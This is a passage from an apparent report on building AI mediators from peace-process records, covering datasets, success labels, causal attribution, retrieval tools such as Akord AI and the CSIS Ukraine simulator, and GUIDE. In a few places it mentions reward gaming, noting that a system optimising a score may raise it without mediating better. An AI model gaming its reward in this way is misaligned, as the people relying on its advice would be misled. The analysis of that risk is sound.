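Collecting failed rounds is the best correction because it adds the missing evidence. Arı's dataset includes talks regardless of outcome. *Introducing the African Peace Processes (APP) dataset* (Duursma and Gamez, 2023) does the same for mediated and unmediated negotiation rounds in Africa from 1989 to 2019. It also includes conflicts in which no government took part, and gives the month in which each round began and ended.

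These datasets don't contain what people said, but a developer could use them as a list from which to choose failed rounds at random, then ask the mediators for their notes or an interview. With fifty randomly chosen rounds, the developer could estimate how common a particular mistake is in failed talks to within about 14 percentage points. If mediators volunteered the rounds instead, the developer couldn't calculate how far they were from typical, even with five hundred of them. Some mediators would refuse or have died, so the developer should also record which rounds could not be recovered.

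Artificial accounts of failed talks are a poor substitute for the missing records. A model can write a plausible account of talks breaking down, but it would base it on the failures it had already read about, which are mostly the famous ones. It can't supply the reasons a secret channel closed in a war that no archive covers. When a mediator asks about such a war, an AI adviser should say that it has no comparable cases instead of offering a success rate from the wars that left records.

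## Judging outcomes and crediting the mediator

El Salvador's government and the FMLN signed their peace accord in January 1992 and have not gone back to war. But in March 1993, five days after a UN truth commission reported on the war's atrocities, the legislature passed an amnesty that blocked most prosecutions until the supreme court struck it down in 2016. And in 2015 the country had more than 6,600 murders, compared with an average of some 6,250 deaths a year during the war, which killed about 75,000 people in twelve years. A developer who considered only whether the war resumed might label every move by the UN mediator as an example to copy.

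El Salvador did not return to war after its peace accord, but victims largely did not get justice, so whether the accord succeeded depends on which outcome is used to judge it. Someone has to choose one of these criteria, or combine them, before using records of the talks to train an AI mediator or score its advice.

### Six definitions of success

A signature is the easiest label to collect, but it can be badly misleading. Rwanda's government and the rebel Rwandan Patriotic Front signed the Arusha Accords in August 1993 under strong outside pressure. The genocide that followed in 1994 killed about 800,000 people, roughly fifty times as many as the civil war had, according to *Mediating post-Civil War Peace* (Chen, Lyu and Flint, 2024). A system rewarded for signatures would treat Arusha as an example to follow. Human mediators can also be tempted to aim for a signature. The HD Centre's *It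 ain't over 'til it's over* notes that many people criticise them for "getting a deal and getting out".

A ceasefire that holds is a better label because researchers can check it against death counts. *Impeding fatal violence through third-party diplomacy* examined deaths in African conflicts between 1993 and 2007. Deaths fell substantially and stayed lower after mediation on the main issue of the war, but fell only slightly and briefly after mediation on other topics. A developer can get feedback from death counts within months. The drawback is that armies also stop shooting to rearm.

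Implementation scores, such as those in the Peace Accords Matrix, track for years how fully the parties carry out an accord. Higher scores correlate with peace, but Rohner (2022), in *Mediation, Military and Money*, points out that peace may lead to implementation rather than result from it, since parties who get on better find it easier to keep their promises. A simple average of the scores also treats all promises as equally important. If the parties keep 19 of 20 promises, the accord scores 95 percent, even if the one they broke was to disarm.

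An accord can be judged by whether war returns within five years, but the result depends on how many deaths count as a war, and the accord still passes if war resumes in the sixth year. The test is also slow. In December 2026, an accord signed in 2022 or later can't yet have a full five-year score. And a country can pass without being at peace in any ordinary sense. *Why Peace Processes Fail* describes places stuck in "neither war, nor peace", which fits El Salvador in 2015 fairly well.

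A developer could also ask the parties whether they were satisfied. *Mediating International Crises* reports experiments in which people who negotiated with a mediator were more satisfied with the outcome than people who negotiated without one. But in a real war, a party that agreed to talks only to gain time may be very satisfied with them. Delegates' satisfaction is also weak evidence of whether the outcome is good for people who weren't in the room.

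Those people include most of the victims. Justice for them is the hardest label to score, because it can take decades and victims disagree about what it requires. A dataset can record whether a government paid the reparations it promised, but not whether the recipients thought them just.

Each label could teach a system a different bad habit:

| Label | When the score is available | What a system might wrongly learn |
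|---|---|---|
| Signature | On the day | To write vague text that each side reads its own way |
| Ceasefire that holds | After weeks or months | To freeze the front line and leave the dispute alone |
| Implementation score | Every year for up to ten years | To include only promises that are easy to keep |
| No return to war | After five years | To treat repression as peace |
| Satisfaction of the parties | Soon after the talks | To please the delegates at other people's expense |
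| Justice for victims | Often after decades | To insist on terms that armed leaders will refuse |

The choice of label also affects which mediators look skilful. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compared three styles of mediation in international crises between 1918 and 2001. Facilitators mainly help the parties communicate, formulators propose solutions, and manipulators use pressure and rewards. Manipulation did the most to produce formal agreements and end the crisis, while facilitation did the most to reduce tension afterwards.

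*Finding a Peace that Lasts* (Reid, 2017) similarly distinguishes, for civil wars, between a mediator's money and power and the credibility that comes from historical and cultural ties to the country. Money and power helped most with getting the parties to sign an agreement. Agreements brokered by mediators with credibility lasted more than twice as long as agreements brokered by mediators without it, according to Peace Science Digest's *Types of mediator leverage and the strength of peace agreements*.

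Suppose a mediator has two drafts. The parties have an 80 percent chance of signing the vague one, which would then have a 40 percent chance of lasting five years. They have a 50 percent chance of signing the detailed one, which would then have an 80 percent chance of lasting that long. A system that maximises signatures would choose the vague draft, although the detailed one is more likely to produce a lasting agreement (40 percent against 32). If thousands of people will die in the next month without a deal, the vague draft may still be the right choice. A developer should keep the scores for signing and durability separate and have the system show the mediator the trade-off, because combining them would build a political judgment into the software.

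### Early gains and later risks

Mediation may also help at first and do harm later. Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace*, found this pattern in international crises from 1918 to 2001, and argues that it explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether mediation works. Beardsley's explanation is that a mediator's threats and rewards can make an agreement attractive for the moment, but when the mediator loses interest and the parties' demands change, the parties are left with a deal they would not have made on their own.

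Beardsley used duration analysis, which follows each case over time and estimates the hazard, the rate at which peace that has lasted so far breaks down. The analysis allowed the effect of mediation on the hazard to change over time. Mediation lowered the risk of renewed conflict at first and raised it later.

Ruhe (2018), in *Quantifying Change Over Time*, reanalysed this finding and concluded that it was misleading. A higher hazard later doesn't mean that fewer mediated agreements survive overall, because more of them are still alive to face it. The share still at peace after t years is

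S(t) = exp(−H(t)),

where H(t) is the sum of the hazards up to that point. In an invented example, the hazard without mediation is always 0.10 a year. With mediation, it is 0.04 for the first five years and 0.13 after that.

| Years since the agreement | Still at peace without mediation | Still at peace with mediation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 82% |
| 10 | 37% | 43% |
| 15 | 22% | 22% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% |

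From the sixth year on, mediation raises the hazard, which is the risk that an agreement that has lasted so far will fail. But a larger share of mediated agreements than unmediated ones is still intact until the fifteenth year. A researcher who looked only at the hazard would date the harm ten years too early, so Ruhe recommends plotting the whole survival curve.

The hazard can also rise without mediation having done any harm. Without a mediator, the weakest agreements may collapse in the first year and leave only strong ones. If mediation helps the weak ones last longer, some of them will still collapse later, which will make the later figures look worse.

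Another objection is selection, since mediators seem to get the hard cases. Beardsley studied crises between states, so the finding may also not apply to civil wars. Pospieszna and Schneider (2011) describe studies of mediation's long-term effects as scarce and often ambiguous, and cite one that found no effect on how long peace lasts.

Beardsley's later work blames pressure more than mediation in general. In *Using the Right Tool for the Job*, Beardsley (2013) advises mediators to save heavy pressure for stopping mass killing and to apply less pressure when a lasting settlement matters more. Arusha is a warning example. Outsiders pushed for the deal and promised peacekeepers, but the force arrived late and was weaker than expected, while Hutu extremists whom the negotiators had left out gained strength.

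If the harm comes from mediators leaving, staying should help. Chen and colleagues studied agreements signed after civil wars between 1989 and 2011 and found that peace was more likely to last when mediators had helped both design and implement the agreement. Part of that result could be circular, because mediators can't help implement an agreement that collapses in its first month. The agreements with continuing mediation had therefore already survived the most dangerous weeks.

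Beardsley's evidence for the early benefit is stronger than the evidence for the later harm. The later harm is plausible where outsiders forced a deal and then left, but it isn't well enough established to train a model to treat it as a general rule. If an AI adviser suggests using pressure, it should at least address which outsiders will still be involved in five years.

### What would have happened anyway

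Even with an agreed label, a developer has to work out how much of the outcome the mediator caused. In 1979 a *Washington Post* editorial credited President Carter's mediation at Camp David with transforming relations between Egypt and Israel. Beardsley's dissertation, *Politics by means other than war*, argues that this gives Carter too much credit. After five wars, both countries knew how damaging another would be. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had already taken an enormous political risk by visiting Jerusalem in 1977. Neither government wanted to offend the United States by letting the summit fail. The dissertation also argues that repeated failure to end the Congo war of 1998 to 2002 is weak evidence about the mediators' skill, because so many governments and rebel groups were fighting.

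Statisticians describe the problem with potential outcomes. For a given deadlock i, let Yᵢ(a) be what would happen if the mediator made move a, and Yᵢ(b) what would happen after move b. The effect of choosing a over b is

Yᵢ(a) − Yᵢ(b).

The mediator can make only one of the moves at that moment, so nobody ever sees both outcomes. If moves were randomly assigned to deadlocks, researchers could still estimate the average difference in outcomes, because the groups would be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. Moves in real peace talks are not assigned at random, so researchers have to compare deadlocks that may have differed from the start.

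The answer also depends on what move b is. Suppose that in El Salvador the commission on army officers had a 70 percent chance of breaking the deadlock, a different proposal also had a 70 percent chance, and a recess had a 30 percent chance. Choosing the commission then raised the chance of success by 40 percentage points compared with a recess, but didn't raise it compared with the other proposal. A system that advises mediators needs the second comparison as much as the first, because a mediator usually has several reasonable options.

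Four other causes often compete with the mediator for credit:

- **Military stalemate or defeat.** The 2005 peace in Aceh followed gains by the Indonesian army as well as the Indian Ocean tsunami. Martti Ahtisaari, the mediator, had no means of pressuring either side, and Beardsley describes him as shaping a momentum for peace that already existed.
- **Outside sponsors.** Joshi (2025) argues that mediation is more likely to succeed in countries that belong to more international organisations with economic leverage over them.
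- **Peacekeepers.** Rohner gives Bosnia as a case where military peacekeeping prevented a return to violence, which leaves less of the credit for the American mediators at Dayton.
- **A change of leader.** Angola's government and the UNITA rebels signed a ceasefire in April 2002, six weeks after the army killed UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi. Years of mediation before that had failed to end the war.

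A standard bargaining model, which Rohner sets out, shows why it can be impossible to divide the credit between such causes. Sides A and B are fighting over something worth R. Fighting on would cost them c_A and c_B. A thinks its chance of winning is p_A, while B thinks A's chance is p_B. A will accept no share smaller than p_A − c_A/R, because it expects to do better by fighting. B will offer no share larger than p_B + c_B/R. They have no deal that both would accept if

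p_A − p_B > (c_A + c_B)/R.

War continues when the sides' disagreement about who is winning is larger than their losses from fighting, measured as a share of what they are fighting over. A mediator can reduce the disagreement by passing on reliable information. A stalemate increases the losses. Sponsors can add rewards for peace, and peacekeepers reduce what a side can gain from a surprise attack.

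Suppose A thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning and B thinks A's chance is 30 percent, a gap of 30 points. A deal is possible only when the gap is smaller than the combined cost of fighting, which starts at 20 percent of the prize. A mediator narrows the gap to 24 points and a stalemate raises the cost to 26 percent, so a deal becomes possible. Neither change would have been enough alone, because the mediator would have left a gap of 24 against a cost of 20, and the stalemate a gap of 30 against a cost of 26. Since the deal needed both, either could be given all of the credit, and a developer who splits it equally is using an arbitrary rule.

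A mediator needs to know what a move would change given the stalemate, the sponsors and the leaders at the time, so a training example has to include those conditions along with the move. The mediator doesn't need to know anyone's share of the credit for the outcome.

Treaty texts can be just as misleading as mediators' moves. Rohner cites research on treaties between the United States and American Indians, whose terms became harsher as the Indians lost economic and military strength. That loss of strength may also have reduced the fighting. A model trained only on the clauses and the later violence could predict that harsh terms bring peace.

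### Learning from choices already made

A developer will eventually want to know whether a new system would have done better than the mediators in the archive. Websites face a similar problem when they want to compare a new way of choosing advertisements with the old one, and they can solve it from their logs. The estimate of how well the new system would do is

V = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / b(aᵢ | xᵢ)] yᵢ.

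For each of the n decisions in the log, xᵢ is the situation, aᵢ is the choice made, and yᵢ is the result, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The old decision-maker would make that choice in that situation with probability b, and the new system would make it with probability π. Dividing by b gives extra weight to choices the old decision-maker was unlikely to make. Researchers use the same correction when they compare mediated and unmediated conflicts.

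In the invented example below, a mediator faced 100 deadlocks and was more likely to propose a commission when the parties were tired of fighting.

| State of the parties | Deadlocks | Commission proposed | Deadlock broken after the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired of fighting | 50 | 40 | 28 |
| Confident of winning | 50 | 10 | 3 |

Suppose a new system would propose a commission every time. The mediator's commissions worked in 31 of 50 cases, or 62 percent, but that rate is too high a forecast for the system because most of those cases were easy ones, with tired parties. The mediator's probability of proposing a commission was 0.8 with tired parties and 0.2 with confident ones. Dividing the successes in each group, 28 and 3, by these probabilities gives a corrected estimate of (28/0.8 + 3/0.2)/100, or 50 percent.

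The correction works only if b is right. If the developer thought that the mediator proposed commissions to confident parties 5 percent of the time, the estimate would jump to 95 percent. A website's operator knows b exactly because the site's own software made the choice, but no archive of peace talks records it. Mediators' notes sometimes record what they did and occasionally why, but not how close they came to doing something else.

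A developer could try to estimate b from the mediator's past behaviour, but would need a record of everything the mediator was reacting to, perhaps including a delegate's tone of voice or a remark over dinner. If the mediator noticed that the parties were tired and the notes don't mention it, the developer gets 62 percent again. As with any weighting, there is also nothing to weight for a choice that the mediator never made.

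The problem is much worse for long sequences of decisions. Suppose a peace process has ten important decisions, and at each one the mediator had a 50 percent chance of doing what the new system would do. The mediator would have made all ten of the system's choices in about one process in 1,024. With 170 processes, the developer would most likely find no such example.

Mediators could make future records more useful by writing down a rough probability for each option before choosing. These estimates would be unreliable, because people don't know their own habits very well. When mediators have no preference, such as about which of two minor issues to discuss first, they could toss a coin instead. This does no harm and makes b exactly one half. Tossing a coin over a proposal on which a ceasefire might depend would be irresponsible, so developers will learn more from this method about minor choices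 than about important ones.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Even perfect random assignment would need more peace processes than exist. To compare two methods with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of cases required for each method is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from using a 5 percent significance test, which wrongly finds a difference one time in twenty when there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80 percent power, which is a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

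Distinguishing a 50 percent success rate from a 60 percent one takes about 385 cases per method, or 770 in all. Distinguishing 50 percent from 70 percent takes about 90 per method, or 180 in all. PA-X covers about 170 peace processes, so even if each had been randomly assigned to one of two methods, there would be slightly too few to detect an improvement of 20 percentage points, which would be extraordinary for a single technique.

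With 85 processes for each method, a study would have only about a one in four chance of detecting a real 10-point improvement. It would also exaggerate any improvement it detected, since a difference would have to reach about 15 points to be statistically significant. A developer who searched the data for effective techniques could easily fill a training set with such exaggerated results. If the developer tested 20 useless techniques, on average one would appear to make a difference.

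Waiting for more data won't solve this. The record has grown by fewer than five processes a year, so 770 would take more than 160 years. Vuković (2026), in *Mediated peace agreements*, finds that the share of conflicts with international mediation and the number of mediated agreements have declined since the early 1990s, especially between 2013 and 2021.

Smaller outcomes are more common. For example, a developer could check whether a delegation was still willing to discuss a proposal a week later, and a single peace process might supply dozens of examples. These examples are not independent, and an encouraging reply can turn out to mean as little as the signatures at Arusha. Still, this is probably the only kind of outcome for which mediators could collect hundreds of comparable cases within a few years.

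### Close study of single cases

Researchers can also learn about cause and effect from a single peace process by reconstructing it step by step, a method called process tracing. They list possible explanations for an event, work out what evidence each would have left, and look for it.

On the eleventh day at Camp David, Sadat announced that he was leaving. Carter went to see him and persuaded him to stay, and two days later the leaders signed the accords. Perhaps Carter's appeal saved the summit, or perhaps Sadat was bluffing and would have stayed anyway. Suppose a historian found an Egyptian official's note from that morning with instructions to prepare Cairo for the failure of the talks. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely such a note would be if Sadat meant to leave:

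odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | meant to leave) / P(evidence | bluffing).

The historian might put the chance of finding such a note at 60 percent if Sadat meant to leave and 15 percent if he was bluffing. Finding one would then multiply the odds that he meant to leave by four, so even odds would become four to one, or an 80 percent probability. The historian would need further evidence to show that Carter, and not one of Sadat's own advisers, changed Sadat's mind.

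Those percentages are judgements, and two historians may disagree about them. But writing them down shows exactly where they disagree and makes it easier to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If Carter's memoir and an aide's memoir both rely on Carter's account of the conversation, they are one piece of evidence.

Process tracing can rule out some claims that a dataset cannot. If the minutes show that a delegation made a concession before the mediator proposed it, the proposal didn't cause the concession, however well the two correlate across 170 processes. Close reading can also reveal a cause that nobody thought to code, or show that a recess everyone took for a breakdown was the mediator's idea. Statistics are still necessary to find out how often a method works, because a move that rescued one negotiation might do harm in many others.

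Quantitative and qualitative methods work best together. The University of Birmingham's *Learning from Failure* project combined statistics and machine learning on large sets of peace agreements with interviews of negotiators and mediators. It also examined fourteen peace processes that relapsed into violence and later ended in a negotiated settlement, including Aceh, Bougainville, Sierra Leone and four in the Philippines. Researchers can therefore compare a failed attempt with a successful one in the same country, which holds much of the history constant. But because all fourteen eventually succeeded, researchers cannot use them alone to learn how these conflicts differ from those in which every attempt failed.

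Process tracing could supply a few dozen carefully judged examples for an AI mediator. Two researchers should trace each case separately and record how confident they are that the mediator's move mattered, what the mediator could have done instead, and what other causes contributed. They should also be free to answer "unknown". Many of the most famous moves in mediation would probably get that label, and a model that learned to copy them anyway would be copying them for their reputation, without good evidence that they helped.

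## Building a system from the records

Developers start with a language model that already writes fluently and has been trained on a great deal of text about war. A few dozen well-judged examples could not teach a computer to mediate without that earlier training. The table lists five main ways to add peace records to such a model, each requiring more from the records than the one above it.

| Method | What it needs | What the records supply | How failure shows |
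|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Texts that a program can search | Thousands of agreements, few talk records | The passages are irrelevant, or don't support the answer |
| Fine-tuning on documents | A body of text new to the model | Agreements it has probably read, and notes that are mostly closed | Fluent drafts with clauses suited to another war |
| Imitating mediators | Many situations, each paired with a good move | A few dozen careful examples at best | Sensible opening moves, then poor ones once the talks take an unfamiliar turn |
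| Learning from a reward | A score that is quick to get and hard to cheat | Slow and disputed outcomes | Scores rise while mediators find the advice worse |
| Practice in simulation | Artificial parties that behave like real ones | Background and opening positions | Success that real parties don't repeat |

### Retrieval: Akord AI and PILPG

A retrieval system splits its documents into passages and converts each one into an embedding. It also converts the user's question into an embedding, finds the passages with the most similar embeddings, and gives them to a language model with an instruction to answer from them. The system can retrieve the wrong passage or the model can misread the right one, and the user sees a confident answer with a citation either way. If the right passage reaches the model 80 percent of the time and the model reads it correctly in 90 percent of those cases, only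 72 percent of answers will be both correct and based on the right passage.

The clearest example in peacebuilding is Akord AI, a chat assistant that the non-governmental organisation Conflict Dynamics International developed for Sudanese activists, officials and mediators. In December 2024 its library held 1,500 documents about Sudan, mostly past peace agreements, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Can AI bring peace to the Middle East?* (2024). By August 2025 it held more than 3,000, including constitutions and case studies on women's inclusion, according to the Center for Intercultural Dialogue's *Peace by Prompt* (2025). The assistant works in English and Arabic. A launch statement on the website of BIMA, a British digital industry association, says the assistant cites its sources automatically and lets users upload their own documents.

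The launch statement calls the assistant "custom-trained", and the Bureau also describes it as trained on the documents. The citations and the curated library suggest that it uses retrieval instead, perhaps with some fine-tuning. This matters to users because developers can remove the effect of a bad document much faster from a retrieval system than from a fine-tuned model.

The published evidence on Akord AI's accuracy is thin. According to the article that Center for Intercultural Dialogue quotes, the closed library has so far prevented hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, but the article doesn't include the number of answers checked. If a tester checks n answers and finds no hallucinations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95 percent confidence), so even after 300 answers with no hallucinations, the rate could be one in a hundred.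 A model can also misread a document in the closed library.

The more serious criticism concerns the library's contents. Conflict Dynamics International promotes "political accommodation", a method based on power-sharing and compromise, and The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found this outlook in the assistant's recommendations. Jonas Horner, who has worked on Sudanese peace negotiations, told the Bureau that armed groups "fighting their way to the table" to be accommodated helped cause the present war. The Bureau also reports that a chatbot drawing on past agreements tends to recommend approaches that failed, and gives only shallow answers about why they failed. A library of signed texts can be expected to have this problem, since an agreement can't record why it later collapsed. Akord AI's developers say they know of these risks and want more documents and feedback from Sudanese users.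 They have also made the training data public, so critics can at least check which views are missing.

The Public International Law & Policy Group (PILPG), which advises parties to peace talks, offers a broader set of tools but says less about how they work. PILPG's *Peace Negotiation Tools* lists ten AI advisers in use and 14 more planned. The Historical Precedent adviser is meant to find comparable peace processes and identify what worked, what failed and which lessons might apply. Another adviser drafts chapters of agreements, and a third looks for weaknesses in a proposal. PILPG doesn't say which documents the precedent adviser uses, how it decides that something "worked", or whether anyone has tested its answers.

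The 14 advisers still to be released include those for timing talks, packaging concessions and breaking deadlocks. The public record offers the least help with these tasks, though PILPG doesn't give that as the reason these advisers aren't out yet. According to Paul R. Williams' *Beta Intelligence Suite*, the tools open inside ChatGPT, so a mediator who enters real notes takes on the legal and security risks of using an outside chat service.

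### A precedent query: sharing a port

Suppose two sides in a civil war both want a port, and the mediator's adviser asks an assistant for ways to share control of it. The question is too broad because control of a port includes guarding the gates, running the docks, inspecting cargo and spending the customs revenue, and the parties may care about only one of these. The assistant should search for each separately. A search for the letters "port" would also return every record containing "airport", "passport" or "support".

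A good search would find the 2018 agreement on Hodeidah in Yemen, which deals with all four.

| Question | What the parties agreed at Hodeidah | What the text left open |
|---|---|---|
| Who guards the port? | Local security forces, under Yemeni law | Whose forces counted as local |
| Who runs and inspects it? | The existing ports corporation, with the UN in a leading supporting role | Whether the UN could overrule the managers |
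| Who gets the revenue? | The central bank's Hodeidah branch, towards public salaries | Which of two rival central banks the branch answered to |
| Who oversees the withdrawal of troops? | A joint committee with a UN chair | What would happen if one side stayed |

Retrieval is good at producing the middle column, which might take a junior lawyer a day. The right-hand column requires a reader who knows Yemen. Each side took "local security forces" to mean its own people, so an assistant that copied the phrase into a new draft would reproduce the disagreement.

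The search would also miss useful older precedents because PA-X begins in 1990. In 1920, Poland and the Free City of Danzig agreed to run Danzig's harbour through a board with equal numbers of members from each side and a neutral president. This is a closer model of shared control than Hodeidah.

The adviser will then want to know whether the arrangement worked. The large assault on Hodeidah that many people feared did not take place after the agreement, but Western governments had been pressing the Saudi-led coalition to stop since the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi that October, and aid agencies were warning of famine if the port closed. The parties never fully carried out the revenue clause, so it is unlikely to explain the coalition's restraint. The agreement contains none of this information, so an assistant relying on it could easily report that UN supervision of a port prevents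 fighting. The search would also miss ports that one side captured, because nobody wrote a clause about sharing them.

Adding more agreements to the library would give the adviser more clauses without solving this problem. The assistant should therefore show, beside each clause, what the parties carried out and what else was happening at the time. It should also mark the clause's effect as unknown unless someone has studied it. The Peace Accords Matrix couldn't supply this information for Hodeidah because it covers only comprehensive accords.

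### The Ukraine tools at CSIS

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has made the best-known attempt to apply past agreements to a current war. IADS's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* (2025), a summary of an article in The Economist, describes a system for the war in Ukraine that combines 374 peace agreements, data from experts playing negotiation games, and specialists' views on trade-offs. CSIS's own publications describe separate tools, and they don't say that the one that scores peace deals uses past agreements.

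In CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, published in February 2025, Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen put the full texts of 333 UCDP agreements, dated 1989 to 2018, into a retrieval system with 79 news articles about possible talks. (The figure of 374 may come from a later release of UCDP's data.) They used Donovan, a commercial data-analysis platform, to ask a language model a fixed sequence of questions. They asked what past agreements had in common, then what the articles said about Ukraine, then what might block a deal, and finally asked for draft agreements.

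The model produced three drafts. The minimal one had a ceasefire and a Russian withdrawal but no security guarantees or monitoring. The middle one added a buffer zone, monitors and Ukrainian neutrality, but Ukraine would not have recovered all its land. The most ambitious one included a mutual defence pact between Ukraine and Russia. Most UCDP agreements end civil wars, after which former enemies have to live in one state and often share an army, so the library may have led the model to propose this pact. When the researchers asked for a version closer to Ukraine's interests, the model wrote one in which Ukraine stayed non-aligned but could later join NATO, a contradiction the researchers pointed out.

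Reynolds and Jensen checked the answers against research on how wars end, and the broad themes matched. They didn't run the same questions without the library, so their test doesn't show what the 333 agreements contributed. The model identified territory and security guarantees as the main issues, which a regular newspaper reader could also have named. Both were still the central obstacles in September 2026, according to Taylor (2026) in *Russia–Ukraine Peace & Stability*.

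The *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator* scores deals that a user drafts from 20 possible provisions, and shows how Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe would probably react. CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* explains the method. The team used AI to help identify the 20 provisions in peace proposals published since January 2024. It then asked policy specialists and people close to the negotiations to give each provision two ratings from 0 to 10 for each party, one for how well it served the party's interests and one for how willing the party would be to compromise. A statistical model handled disagreement among the raters. The simulator also shows the minimum below which each party would probably leave the talks, based on what that party could expect without a deal.

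The simulator is therefore an organised summary of expert opinion, which can be useful to a negotiator. Its weakness is that the experts rated provisions one at a time. Twenty provisions can make more than a million packages (2²⁰), and a provision's value often depends on the rest of the package. Ukraine might reject a demilitarised zone on its own but accept one with foreign troops behind it. *Strategic Headwinds* doesn't mention the game data, so the data's role in the system is unclear.

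CSIS also tried replacing the experts with a model. For *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?* (October 2025), researchers had GPT-4o-mini play the national leaders and answer the survey. They gave it mostly news articles, asked each question 1,000 times and averaged the answers. Averaging reduces random variation but doesn't correct a consistent bias. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 1,000 has a standard error of about 0.06, but if the model's answers about Russia are consistently 3 points too pessimistic, the average will be too.

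In CSIS's *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?*, the model's and experts' answers agreed that NATO membership was ruled out for now and that Ukraine would not formally recognise Russia's occupation. The model predicted much less flexibility from Moscow on Ukrainian rearmament than most of the experts did, and its answers were less favourable to sanctions relief for Russia. Neither set of answers can be checked against a settlement yet. Atlantic Council's *Where the Russia-Ukraine peace talks stand after Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that US-brokered talks were still going on in Abu Dhabi in November 2026. Agreement with the experts is also weak support for the model's answers, because the model had been exposed to news coverage that such experts help to shape.

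CSIS researchers Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds seem to recognise the gap. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, which they wrote after a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technologists, recommends building evaluations specifically for mediation and starting with a narrow pilot of a simulation tool.

### Fine-tuning, retrieval or neither

Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) reports that Jensen told NPR the Ukraine project began by training a model on hundreds of treaties, but the published method is retrieval. People who sell or describe these tools often use "trained" for both training and retrieval, so buyers should ask which one they mean.

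Training on public agreements may add little, because general models have probably read many of them already. A developer can get a rough idea by giving the unaided model the first half of a clause and seeing whether it completes the rest word for word. Famous texts such as the Good Friday Agreement are likely to pass this test, and a truce between two villages is likely to fail it. (Failing doesn't prove that the model never saw the text, since models memorise only part of what they read.)

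Jensen argues for specialised training on the grounds that general models misunderstand the language of foreign policy. When his team asked one about deterrence in the Arctic, the answer included speculation about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs. Current models are far less likely to make that mistake, so this reason for fine-tuning is now weaker.

No public study compares an unaided model, the same model with retrieval, and a fine-tuned version on peace negotiations. The nearest evidence comes from Chinese civil disputes and covers only the first two. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models act as mediators and name the laws that applied to each dispute. They scored each model by the share of the laws listed by human experts that it found. Retrieving ten legal provisions raised that share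 from 6 to 19 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 30 to 36 percent for DeepSeek-V3, the best of the seven.

Retrieval helped every model, and generally helped most where the model's own knowledge was weakest. Newer models may gain even less on well-known material. The test doesn't penalise a model for citing irrelevant laws, and finding the right statute is easier to score than finding a relevant precedent from another war. Still, the pattern suggests that a mediation team should focus on documents that are unlikely to be in the model's training data, such as local truces, Arabic originals, recent agreements and the team's own notes.

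A fair comparison for peace talks would put the same questions to all three versions and have mediators mark the answers without knowing which version wrote them. It should use more than one underlying model, because two teams with identical libraries could get quite different advice if their models differ. Michigan Public reports that CSIS tested eight models on tens of thousands of questions about international crises. GPT-4o and Claude chose force in fewer than 17 percent of scenarios, while three others favoured escalation in up to 45 percent.

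Fine-tuning on documents makes more sense for teaching a format or a specialised kind of reading. Project Didi, an Israeli start-up, trained a model on the language people used in the years before the Good Friday Agreement, then began adapting it to find moments in the Gaza war when a deal might be acceptable. Its founder told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the model showed that timing can matter more than content. A single peace process can't show that, because we can't observe how the same terms would have fared at a different time. The start-up also had less Palestinian than Israeli media to work with, and in late 2024 it was not yet using its Palestinian model, so the tool could follow only the Israeli side even though it was meant to detect when both sides were ready.

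### Copying mediators and rewarding results

Training a model to imitate a mediator makes the recorded moves more probable, which means maximising

Σ log π(aᵢ | xᵢ),

where xᵢ, aᵢ and π are again the situation, the mediator's choice and the model's probability of making it. The formula contains no term for whether the move was wise. A mediator's blunder counts as much as a breakthrough unless someone has removed it from the examples.

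Errors also build up over a conversation. A model that matches the mediator on 95 percent of moves has only a 36 percent chance of matching all of the first 20 (0.95²⁰). After the first mismatch, the talks may enter a situation that no mediator in the archive faced, so the model has no example to follow. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that, in the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps, so talks twice as long could produce four times the error. Developers usually fix this by having an expert correct the model in the situations its own moves lead to. For peace talks, experienced mediators would have to spend many hours with a simulator, which is expensive but possible.

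Training with a reward lets a model find moves that no mediator has tried, but it requires a score to optimise. Peace records lack a reliable one, as the disputes over what counts as success show. Scores from people are easier to collect in small discussions. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a divided group might endorse, was trained on participants' judgements of such drafts. However, a model trained hard on any such score will find ways to raise it without mediating better.

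### GUIDE: a rulebook from 432 conversations

In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) improved an AI facilitator without changing the model or using peace records. Their system, GUIDE, writes its own rulebook in plain English. They recruited 432 people online, in 144 groups of three, and gave each group three tasks with an AI facilitator. The groups discussed a policy question, divided real money with unequal bargaining power, and tried to agree on a charity. This produced 432 conversations, each with its result and the participants' ratings.

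The facilitator in these conversations followed instructions that the researchers had written for each task. GUIDE did not see those instructions. It began with an empty rulebook and improved it in a loop:

1. One model reads a batch of conversations, with their ratings and results, and writes down lessons.
2. Another model turns the lessons into new or revised rules.
3. At selected moments in other conversations, the facilitator drafts one response with the old rulebook and one with the new, and cites the rules it used.
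4. A judge model picks the better response without knowing which is which. It also marks each cited rule as helpful, harmful or neutral, and its reasons feed into the next round.

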